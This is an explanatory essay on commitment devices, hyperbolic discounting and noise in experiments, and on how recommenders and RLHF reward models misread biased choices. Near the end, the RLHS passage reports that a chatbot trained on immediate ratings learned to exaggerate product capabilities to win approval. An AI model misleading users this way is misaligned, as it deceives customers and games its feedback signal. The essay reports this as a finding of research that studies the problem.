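Many researchers have offered people restrictions whose only benefit is to limit their later choices, such as savings they can't withdraw or pay they lose if they miss a target. Someone with time-consistent preferences who never errs would have no reason to accept. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) lists 33 studies of such offers. On average, 37% of people accepted contracts with a penalty and 45% accepted the removal of an option. When their own money was at stake, 22% accepted a penalty, compared with 47% when the money came from the researchers.

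### Savings accounts that lock money away

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports an experiment with a rural bank in the Philippines. The researchers first asked 1,777 current and former clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos today or 300 in a month, and 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. The bank then offered 710 of these people, chosen at random, an account that locked up deposits until a date or savings total the client set. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, and 202 people (28%) opened it.

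After a year, savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among people offered the account than in a control group. The difference was about 80% of their average savings at the start. Half of the new accounts still held only the 100-peso opening deposit, so a minority of clients did most of the extra saving.

Women who were impatient about today but patient about six months ahead were 15.8 percentage points more likely than other women to open the account. The standard error was 8.5 points, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. Among men the difference was only 4.6 points. Ashraf and colleagues considered ice cream an ideal test of temptation, but answers to similar questions about ice cream and rice did not reliably predict who would open an account.

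Noise probably caused many of the reversals. About 27.5% of people reversed in the direction that hyperbolic discounting predicts, and 19.8% in the opposite direction. If errors were equally common in both directions, they would account for about 72% of the apparently hyperbolic answers. Ashraf and colleagues point out that such errors would hide part of any real link between discounting and uptake, and they found that reversals in the opposite direction did not predict uptake.

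Some clients may have wanted to protect their money from relatives, a motive unrelated to discounting. Married women were no more likely than single women to open the account, which is evidence against the idea that clients mainly wanted to keep money from their husbands. But most single women in the area lived with their extended families, so they may also have wanted to protect their money from relatives.

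### Pay contracts with a penalty

Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, studied 102 data entry workers in India over eight months. The workers earned 0.03 rupees for each field they entered correctly. On randomly chosen days, they could set themselves a target. If they missed it, they earned half the usual rate for that day's work. Meeting the target brought no bonus, so setting one could only lower their pay for a given amount of work. Workers set a target 36% of the time, and doing so raised their output by about 6%.

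Kaur and colleagues also assigned workers at random to different weekly paydays. Output was 8% higher on paydays than at the start of the pay week, the same increase that a 24% higher piece rate would produce. To respond this strongly, an exponential discounter would have to discount by about 4% a day, which would reduce a reward a year away to less than a millionth of its value. A hyperbolic discounter needs a k of only about 0.04 per day, because 1 + 6k is then 1.24 for a payday six days away. She would still value a reward a year away at about 6% of its full value.

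Workers with above-average payday effects set targets 14 percentage points more often than the others. The two groups set targets about equally often at first, but after two months the gap was 21 points, mainly because workers with small payday effects set them less often than before. This is better evidence that discounting drives uptake than the savings study provides, because it links two kinds of behaviour at work and the link grew stronger as workers learned what the contracts did.

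However, a single hyperbola can't explain the size of both effects. The targets raised output as much as an 18% higher piece rate would have. Suppose a worker sets a target half a day before she works and gets paid three days after working. With k = 0.04, the value she places on the pay relative to the effort is only 0.2% higher when she sets the target than when she works. A k of about 0.6 would produce the 18% but also imply a far larger payday effect. Either her impatience rises steeply in the last hours before work, or the targets motivated her in some other way.

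Kaur and colleagues also expected workers to set targets more often the evening before work than that morning, but the workers did not. They suggest that workers were less willing to commit while still unsure about the next day's network speed or their journey to work. Workers on computers less affected by the network set targets 6.6 percentage points more often in the evening, but Kaur and colleagues looked for this explanation only after seeing the main result.

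Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger asked students to divide tedious tasks between dates, in advance and again when the earlier date came. When commitment was free, 59% of the students accepted it, and those with more present bias were more likely to want it. Demand fell sharply when it had even a small price. Kaur and colleagues note that the students showed present bias about effort but not about cash. Among the workers in their own study, choices between cash payments did not predict payday effects or targets either.

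### Contracts to go to the gym more, and to go less

Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest commitments to visit more and commitments to visit less. Members chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least 12 times in the next four weeks. They also chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited 11 times or fewer. Most members answered the same questions for thresholds of 8 and 16 visits. One randomly selected question from the study determined what each person received.

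| Threshold | Took the contract to go more | Took the contract to go less | Took "less" among those who took "more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

About 21% of members took both a contract to go at least 12 times and a contract to go fewer than 12 times, when only 15% would have done so if the two choices were unrelated. Self-control can explain why someone would take either contract but not both, because she can't want to make herself go at least 12 times and also want to make herself go fewer.

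Carrera and colleagues explain the pattern by errors in valuing the contracts. People have to predict how often they will go, how a penalty would change that number, and how likely they are to fail. People who make larger errors are more likely to accept both contracts, even if both are bad for them. Even errors that average out to zero can increase uptake of an unpopular option. For example, if 5% of people want a contract and 10% of all choices are mistakes, 14% take it.

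Softmax noise alone probably isn't enough to explain the figures. If both contracts are bad for a person, softmax gives her at most an even chance of taking each one. Among such people, no more than half of those who took the contract to go less would also take the contract to go more. The actual share was 67% at 12 visits and 89% at 8 visits. Some members may have wanted the contract to go more, or thought they would easily meet its target. Others may like to say yes or feel pressure to do so, which Carrera and colleagues include separately in their model.

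Misreading the questions doesn't explain the result well. People who expected to visit often were more likely to take the contract to go more and less likely to take the contract to go less. When Carrera and colleagues excluded people who failed attention or comprehension checks, uptake of the contract to go less fell only from 31% to 30%. People who expected to exceed its limit by two or four visits were nearly as likely to take it as everyone else, so it didn't attract only people who would have stayed within the limit anyway.

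### Does accepting commitment reveal foresight?

The gym members did have self-control problems, and many knew it. Without incentives, they predicted 11.5 visits over four weeks and made 7.2. To measure how aware they were of these problems, Carrera and colleagues asked how much they would pay to receive a reward for each visit. Someone who expects to go eight times should pay about $8 for an extra dollar per visit. If she offers $10, the extra $2 suggests that she values the reward partly because it will get her to the gym more often. Excluding the increase from no reward to $1, members offered an average of $1.20 more for each extra dollar per visit than they expected to earn from it.

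This measure barely predicted who took the contracts. People one standard deviation higher on it were only 2.2 percentage points more likely to take a contract to go more, a correlation of about 0.04. The measure is noisy, since answers at different reward levels had an average correlation of only 0.17, compared with 0.49 for demand across the different contracts to go more. But the standard correction for noise in both the measure and contract demand raises the correlation between them only to about 0.09, so noise in the measure is not the main reason the link is weak.

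Carrera and colleagues also showed a randomly chosen half of the members their past attendance. In the last two waves of the study, they added that earlier participants had overestimated their future visits. This made members more aware of their self-control problems and raised the average extra amount they would pay from $0.66 to about $2. But it reduced uptake of the contracts to go more from about 52% to 44%.

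It may seem odd that people who know they lack self-control would want less commitment. For example, a single gym visit might give a person a later benefit of $15 at an immediate cost that is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20. A contract charges her $10 if she stays home.

| Weight she expects to give later rewards | Value without the contract | Value with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $5.40 | $5.00 |
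| 0.5 | $4.22 | $1.72 |

With a weight of 0.8, the threat of losing $10 makes her go even on days when the visit isn't worth it, so the contract leaves her 40 cents worse off. With a weight of 0.5, she still stays home 37.5% of the time and pays the penalty, so the contract leaves her $2.50 worse off. If she chooses with α = 1 per dollar, she accepts the contract 40% of the time in the first case and only 8% in the second. Learning that she is more impatient makes her less likely to accept because she expects to fail.

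If an onlooker thinks a member is equally likely to have been warned or not, seeing her take a contract to go more should lower his estimate that she was warned from 50% to 46%. To use commitment as evidence in joint inference, he has to allow for noise in how people value the contract as well as in how they behave afterwards. He can't avoid this by looking only at people who took the contract to go more and refused the contract to go less, because Carrera and colleagues found no sign that these people were more aware of their self-control problems.

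The members could still have been discounting. Carrera and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model and estimated that members gave all later benefits a weight of 0.55 on average but expected to give them 0.84. The contract for 12 visits raised attendance by about three and a half visits among those who wanted it and by four among those who did not. Yet 35% of those who wanted and received it missed the target, and Carrera and colleagues estimate that taking the contract made people worse off by an average of $18.69.

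Anett John's *When Commitment Fails* (2019) gives similar evidence from a savings product. Clients chose their own payment schedule and the penalty for breaking it, and 55% defaulted and lost money. One possible explanation is that they knew they had self-control problems but underestimated them, and so chose penalties too small to make them save.

### Why people with foresight may refuse

Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, argues that even a sophisticated person may have little reason to commit. He considers a job that someone can do on any day, but that takes more effort on some days than on others. If she commits to doing it tomorrow, she can't wait for a day when it would be easier.

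In the main example, a person gives everything after today a weight of 0.7. The effort of doing a job costs her $20 on average, and each day of delay costs $5. If the effort is equally likely to cost anything from $0 to $40, then without a commitment she does the job on the first day when the effort costs less than about $14.70. She expects to pay about $16 in total, including delays. Committing to do the job tomorrow would cost her $20 on average, so she should refuse even a free commitment.

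She would accept a free commitment only if each day of delay cost between about $11 and $37. Below that range she would rather wait for an easy day, and above it she would do the job immediately without a commitment. Within the range, commitment is worth at most about $2 to her. If she expects to give later rewards a weight of 0.85 when she will actually give them 0.7, she thinks it is worth at most 46 cents. In both cases, she would refuse to pay a $5 fee for it.

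Laibson concludes that people with present bias will often refuse commitments with even a modest price, though free ones may attract them. This result depends on how much a task's difficulty varies, because people have less reason to keep their options open when it hardly varies. Many real tasks do vary in difficulty, so refusing to commit is weak evidence that a person is naive or doesn't discount.

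When commitment is worth so little either way, a small amount of noise can largely determine who accepts it. With α = 0.2 per dollar, the person in Laibson's example accepts the free commitment 31% of the time, even though it makes her $4 worse off, and 14% of the time if it costs $5. Uptake of 31% would be unremarkable among the 33 studies, even though nobody in this example benefits from the commitment.

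The sharp fall in demand among Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's students suggests less noise. With softmax, a 25-cent price would reduce uptake from 50% to 10% only if α were about 9 per dollar. Carrera and colleagues note that we should expect such a fall if the commitment is worth almost nothing and people make only small errors in valuing it. Noise may therefore matter much more in some experiments than in others, and a gym contract is harder to value than a choice about when to do a few tasks.

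Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, still listed as open questions why commitment is so rare in markets and why people will pay so little for it. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), Laibson suggests that naive people may also end up with commitments without looking for them. They may join an organisation because its members seem to do well, without realising that its restrictions are part of the reason.

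Some people may also precommit to stay motivated, even if they don't expect their willpower to fail. *Conquering the inner couch potato* describes two laboratory tasks in which people could precommit to a larger reward that required effort or waiting. A model in which people precommit to maximise their motivation fitted their choices better than one in which they precommit to guard against weak willpower. People who precommitted more often in one task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.35, but a general tendency to say yes could also produce some consistency of this kind.

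### Noise that looks like discounting

Noise can also distort measurements of discounting. In the model of He and colleagues, an exponential discounter's patience varies between choices, which can make her seem hyperbolic. They found a way to test this without moving rewards further into the future. If a person has a fixed discount curve and softmax noise, her choices must satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If she chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, she must choose A over C at least as often as she makes either of those choices.

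Suppose a person with α = 1 per dollar has a monthly discount factor of 0.2 on half of all occasions and 0.8 on the rest.

| Choice | How often she takes the first option |
|---|---|
| $5 now or $10 in a month | 50% |
| $10 in a month or $9 in a month | 62% |
| $5 now or $9 in a month | 53% |

With any fixed discount curve, the last figure would have to be at least 62%. It is lower because her choice between now and next month depends mostly on whether she feels patient that day, so taking a dollar off the later payment matters little. When she compares the two later payments, the extra dollar is the only difference. An experiment by He and colleagues found violations of this kind when one option was plainly better than another. A single k with softmax noise can't produce them, however steep the discounting.

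In *Myopia and Discounting*, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explain how a perfectly patient person can appear to discount hyperbolically. When she imagines how much she will enjoy something, her forecast contains noise, and the noise increases with delay. A sensible forecaster therefore relies less on what she imagines about distant events and more on what such events are usually like. Suppose the usual value is 0, true values have a variance of V, and the noise in her forecast has a variance of N for each day of delay. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply the value she imagines by

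V/(V + Nd) = 1/(1 + (N/V)d)

This is the hyperbolic discount curve with k = N/V. If V is 100 and N is 20, k is 0.2 per day, so she values a meal five days away at half what she imagines it will be worth. As the meal gets closer, she imagines it more accurately and gives it more weight. She may change her plans in the same direction as Alice, even though she cares equally about every day.

A person with noisy foresight has no reason to commit herself, because she expects to know more later and would rather leave the choice until then. Noisy foresight could explain why the workers in Kaur and colleagues' study worked harder near payday, since they could more easily imagine what the money would buy. But it doesn't explain why workers whose effort rose more near payday were also more likely to set targets that could only reduce their pay.

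Errors in calculation can also look like discounting. Suppose someone has to judge how much of $100 is left after it shrinks by 10% once, and after it shrinks by 10% ten times. The correct answers are $90 and about $35. If she is unsure and moves each answer a quarter of the way towards $50, she says $80 and about $39. Her answers imply a loss of 20% in the first step but only about 9% per step over all ten. If each step were a month's delay, we might think she was especially impatient about the first month.

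This could explain why Enke and colleagues found hyperbolic patterns in calculations that involved no delay. Their result is a strong reason to doubt estimates of k based only on choices between sums of money. It is a weaker objection to the evidence from data entry, because the workers' output changed as payday approached, and observing that change didn't require them to calculate the value of a delayed payment.

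### How well choices reveal k and α

Even when the model is correct, a short questionnaire measures k and α imprecisely. Suppose a person with k = 0.033 per day and α = 0.1 per dollar chooses between $100 in 30 days and an immediate sum. The immediate sums are $10, $20 and so on up to $90, and she answers each question three times. She is indifferent at $50, so the questions are well placed to measure her discounting. The standard formula for large samples gives these approximate 95% ranges:

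| Number of answers | Range for k | Range for α |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.021 to 0.053 | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| 270 | 0.029 to 0.038 | 0.08 to 0.12 |

The noise parameter is harder to estimate than k, relative to its size. More noise also makes k harder to estimate. If her α were 0.05, the standard error of k would be about 50% larger. Because all these questions use the same delay, they can't be used to tell a hyperbolic curve from an exponential one.

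Errors in the model distort the estimate of α. Suppose a person's real α is 1, but her monthly discount factor is sometimes 0.2 and sometimes 0.8. She chooses $5 now over $10 in a month 50% of the time, and $6 now over the same later payment 55% of the time. An observer who assumes that her patience is fixed will infer from this difference that her α is about 0.2.

Estimates can also differ between kinds of reward. In Ashraf and colleagues' survey, appearing hyperbolic about money had a correlation of 0.4 with appearing hyperbolic about rice, and only 0.2 with appearing hyperbolic about ice cream. Noise in the answers would lower these correlations even if each person had one k for everything, so the low correlations don't prove that people discount different things differently.

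Another problem with using money is that choices between payments can reflect the interest rate rather than impatience. Ericson and Laibson quote the economist Frank Ramsey, who pointed out in 1928 that someone who can freely borrow and lend at 5% a year should be equally pleased with £1 now or £1.05 next year, however impatient she is to enjoy things. Many people can't borrow so freely, but an observer who wants to know how strongly a nearby donut tempts someone should still be wary of using a k measured with money.

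## What a preference-learning system gets wrong if it assumes the wrong mechanism

When a recommender infers the wrong preferences from a user's choices, the error changes what she sees next, whereas an onlooker who misinterprets Alice's choice of lunch only ends up with a false belief about her.

Suppose a streaming service offers Dana another episode at 11 pm every night, and she watches it instead of going to bed on 80% of nights. If α = 1, the episode must be worth 1.4 more to her than bed at the moment she chooses. At least two explanations fit:

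- **Liking:** the episode is worth 1.4 more than going to bed, and she pays nothing for it later.
- **Temptation:** the episode gives her 5 tonight and costs her 7.2 in tiredness the next morning, one step later. With k = 1 she values it at 5 − 7.2/2 = 1.4, but without discounting it leaves her 2.2 worse off.

A service that attributes Dana's mistakes only to noise infers that she likes late episodes and that her early nights are mistakes. Suppose it starts with equal odds on a liking of 1.4 and an equally strong dislike. After she watches on eight of ten nights, the odds are about 4,000 to 1 in favour of liking, so the service starts playing the next episode automatically. If autoplay raises her viewing to 95% of nights and the service doesn't account for that effect, its estimate of her liking doubles to 2.9.

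A service that assumes hyperbolic discounting can make the opposite mistake. If Dana enjoys the series and can sleep late, the service wrongly predicts harm the next morning and blocks the episode. The error will be hard to detect, because the service treats a drop in her viewing as success and every attempt to get around the block as another lapse.

Suppose the block cuts her viewing to 20% of nights. Compared with leaving her alone, this makes a tempted Dana better off by 1.3 a night and a contented Dana worse off by 0.8, so the block is worthwhile if the probability that she is tempted is above 39%. The service can't estimate that probability from her viewing alone, because both explanations predict that she watches on 80% of nights. It needs other evidence, such as what she chooses in advance or when she has to get up.

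### When longer visits are worse visits

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a preference-learning service to a party host. The host sees a guest finish a bowl of chips and refills it, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

In their model, a forward-looking "system 2" and an impulsive "system 1" share control of the user. After each item, system 2 wants another with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but system 1 still carries on to the next one with probability p. Every item also uses up time worth 1. An average visit then contains 1/(1 − q) items that she wants and p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. If each wanted item is worth 2, some possible visits look like this:

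| q | p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Length of visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

Better content and more compulsive content both lengthen the visit from six items to nine, but better content raises the visit's value to 7, while more compulsive content lowers it to 1. If p rose to 0.9, a visit would be worth −4, and a user who foresaw this would stop coming. The platform would see engagement climb steadily until she quit. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform wants its users to be happy, so the result doesn't depend on greed.

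One remedy is to collect ratings as well as clicks. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that people give more weight to an item's inherent value, which they call enrichment, when they rate it than when they choose it. Suppose enrichment gets a quarter of the weight in choices and three quarters in ratings, and temptation gets the rest. An item that scores 6 in choices and 4 in ratings then has an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 7.

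Recommending the most enriching items isn't enough, because people may not watch them. One of the three researchers rented *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD and returned it four months later, unwatched. Their recommender therefore bases its recommendations partly on what the user would do instead of watching. It may offer an appealing science show to someone who would otherwise gamble, and something dull to a student who ought to be revising.

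In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, this method beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. A second test used real film ratings, but Anwar and colleagues had to simulate the clicks and treated their own estimates as the truth about the viewers. The tests show that the method works on people who behave as the model assumes. For evidence from real users, Anwar and colleagues cite a Twitter experiment in which people were more satisfied with political tweets selected by their stated preferences than with tweets selected by engagement.

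A user with enough foresight can also train the recommender. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models people who control whether they start an item but not how long they stay. If a tempting video holds someone for 60 minutes on average and a better one for 20, an algorithm that maximizes viewing time will keep offering the tempting one unless she refuses it more than two thirds of the time. Refusing is a form of precommitment, because she gives up some enjoyment now to get better offers later. It is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and the others end up serving the algorithm's objective. Shirali finds that even a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, greatly reduces the foresight required.

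### Simulated people with known biases

To measure how badly a system misjudges someone, researchers need to know what she really wants. That is hard to establish for a real person without assuming something about her biases, so most tests use simulated people.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including softmax noise and hyperbolic discounting. Their basic test used random decision problems with ten states and 64 possible sets of rewards. An observer who treated systematically biased people as merely noisy could do worse than one who ignored their behaviour and kept his prior. For example, if Dana is tempted, a service that learned nothing from her ten nights would still be at even odds, while the noise-only service is almost certain of the wrong answer.

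For seven of the eight kinds of bias, including hyperbolic discounting, an observer who knew the exact bias could learn more about a person's rewards than if the person were perfectly rational. This result is for the most informative setting of each bias, so it doesn't mean that discounting usually helps.

In a driving simulation, short-sighted planning revealed more about a driver's rewards because it made her behaviour depend more on them. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four possible sets of rewards, so the observer's typical probability for the true set stayed at 25%, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and the typical probability rose to 50%. Alice's lapse at Donut North is informative for the same reason. If the onlooker knows her k, the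 lapse limits how strongly she can prefer the vegetarian meal.

Chan and colleagues also found that an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength often did much better than one who assumed the errors were random noise. So a service that correctly suspects temptation doesn't need to know Dana's exact k.

A system can also misread someone's preferences by assuming the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work, loses sleep over it and misses the deadline. A system that attributed this to hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing through the night, and delete her draft so that she could do it again.

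### Adjusting the noise, or learning the bias

One modest repair keeps the softmax model but estimates α instead of leaving it at a default of 1. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues did this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023) by first giving people tasks with known rewards and seeing how often they erred. In simulations, the fitted α improved inference about short-sighted people but not about optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, this method often did much worse than one given the true bias.

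It is safer to guess α too low than too high. Carol often slips at Donut North when her α is 0.1, but an onlooker who assumes α = 1 thinks such a slip is almost impossible, so a single one can convince him that she prefers donuts.

For Dana, a lower α makes the service less confident in its mistaken conclusion but doesn't correct the mistake. With α = 0.1 and the same two hypotheses, ten nights of viewing favour the hypothesis of liking by 2.3 to 1 instead of 4,000 to 1. No positive α would make eight episodes in ten nights evidence that she would rather be in bed.

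Ghosal and colleagues tested their method on seven people, who steered a figure around a grid and compared pairs of routes. Using the fitted α improved the results for the steering task, which slippery controls had made difficult, and didn't worsen them for the comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. We can't conclude much about human biases in general from seven people.

Shah and colleagues had earlier trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans, whatever her biases. They trained it on 7,000 examples of a simulated person's behaviour in mazes where her rewards were known, then used it to infer her rewards in 1,000 more. The table shows how much reward a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum possible.

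| Simulated person | Network assumes no errors | Network assumes softmax noise | Network learns the bias | Exact planner, no bias assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive discounter | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Sophisticated discounter | 87.5% | 77.1% | 91.8% | 96.7% |
| Naive discounter with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 47.7% |
| Sophisticated discounter with noise | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% | 48.0% |

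Learning the bias worked better than either fixed assumption when all three used the same kind of network. But for discounters without noise, an exact planning program that ignored discounting did even better. Shah and colleagues suggest that ignoring a bias can work in these mazes because a person who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is. Alice never reaches the vegetarian restaurant, so ignoring her bias would fail.

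They concluded that the inaccuracy of neural planners outweighed the benefit of learning biases, but that conclusion was about the networks of 2019. The need for known rewards is a more lasting obstacle, because no streaming service has 7,000 cases in which it already knows what Dana wants.

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* presents a model that infers each person's limit on planning. It predicted 44% of moves in mazes, against 20% for softmax, but the researchers had generated those moves with their own model. On human data, the gains were small or absent. In chess, the model predicted 44.17% of moves, against 43.77% for a rival search model. In a game of describing colours, it scored 84.0% against 83.9% for softmax when the researchers grouped players by skill, but 82.7% against 83.5% when they grouped rounds by difficulty.

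The inferred planning budgets still made sense, because stronger chess players and players with more time appeared to search further. A limit on planning also calls for different help than temptation does. Someone who took the nearer reward because she never found the better one needs a hint, but a hint wouldn't help Alice, who already knew where the vegetarian restaurant was.

People may also get better at choosing while the system is collecting data on their choices. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring a learner's preferences and show that no such guarantee is possible in other settings.

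### Feedback used to train language models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model normally uses softmax with one fixed α, so it treats every departure from what people want as random error.

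Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own α. A second language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and then

α = 1/(1 + exp(−s(c − D)))

where c is a cutoff and s sets how sharply α falls around it. With c = 0.5 and s = 10, a choice with D = 0.9 gets an α of 0.02 and one with D = 0.1 gets 0.98. Three suspect choices then count for much less than one sound choice.

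They tested this on a large set of questions designed to provoke biases, simulating people who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before this training, about 1.7% after training with a fixed α, and 67.6% after training with the varying α.

How much the method helps depends on how well the judge recognizes each type of bias. For types the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed α. For the four types where the judge was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy barely changed. The method also needs some sound choices to learn from, because it only reduces the weight of suspect ones.

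Another approach is to ask for ratings later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. A language model supplied the training ratings, and 200 people then tried the chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
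| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots seemed equally good until customers found out what they had bought. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) likewise warns that judgments made on the spot can mislead when consequences come later. Here, the first chatbot had learned to exaggerate what the products could do, so its customers chose because of false beliefs, not temptation. A system that attributed their regret to discounting would wrongly restrict the customers' choices instead of correcting the chatbot.

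### Whose preference counts

Even if the service establishes that Dana discounts hyperbolically and that late episodes leave her tired, it still has to decide at 11 pm whether to offer what she would pick or what would make her better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) traces this choice back to welfare economics.

Evans and colleagues take a person's preference to be whatever gives her the most utility without discounting. No observation of her behaviour could establish this assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise choose to treat system 2's preferences as the "actual" ones, while Anwar and colleagues leave open what enrichment consists of.

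There is a good argument for the long-run view. A hyperbolic discounter's ranking approaches the undiscounted one as all the options move further away, because the weights at delays d and d + 1 become nearly equal. Two steps ahead, Dana values the episode at 5/3 − 7.2/4 = −0.13 and would choose bed. She may also pay to commit herself to going to bed, and if she watches the episode, she may regret it the next day. On this view, the service should turn off autoplay and hold her to the bedtime she planned.

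However, the long-run ranking can differ from the undiscounted one. Someone with Laibson's quasi-hyperbolic curve still discounts exponentially when she plans far ahead. With an extreme δ of 0.6 per step, she would choose the episode no matter how early she planned, since 5 − 0.6 × 7.2 is about 0.7. A service that sent her to bed because the undiscounted total is −2.2 would override both her plans and her impulses.

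There are also reasons to favor the choice Dana makes at 11 pm. By then she knows what kind of day she has had, which she didn't know at breakfast, and she is the one who has to give up the episode. It isn't obvious that her earlier self should decide for her. Her regret the next morning isn't neutral either, because by then the pleasure is over and the tiredness remains. She might wake up wishing she had gone to bed even if the episode's benefit to her was 5 and its harm only 2.

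On this second view, discounting is part of what Dana wants, so the service should play the episode and correct only for slips, such as pressing the wrong button. This view is harder to accept for a smoker who wishes to quit. Following his present choice would mean giving him a cigarette every day, even if he spends most of each day hoping that he won't smoke tomorrow.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that a person may have no single ranking of her options. They count one option as clearly better for her than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available, whatever the timing or framing of the choice. If her choices conflict, the two options stay unranked. A choice can be left out of the comparison if there is evidence that she misunderstood it.

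Suppose the service also has a duller series that would be worth 3 to Dana tonight and leave her just as tired. She prefers the first series to the duller one both in advance and at 11 pm, so the service can safely stop suggesting the duller one. It can't choose between the first series and bed on the same grounds, because her preference between them changes. It could stay neutral by offering "next episode" and "stop" as equally prominent buttons. Letting her set a limit in the afternoon would not be neutral, because it would give the decision to her afternoon self.

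Noise makes this cautious rule hard to apply literally. With α = 1, Dana would pick the dull series over the better one 12% of the time at 11 pm. The rule ranks the better series higher only if she never picks the dull one over it, so it would leave those two unranked as well. The service has to estimate which of her choices are errors before it can tell which of her preferences really conflict.

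Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting people's choices risks paternalism, but reply that they do it only where long-running experiments have shown people to choose less rationally. That is a fair defence when someone judges that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because that answer is wrong whoever gives it and whenever they are asked. Dana's choice of the episode has no such correct answer to check it against. A judge that marked it as a bias would be assuming that her earlier plan to be asleep should take priority over her later choice.
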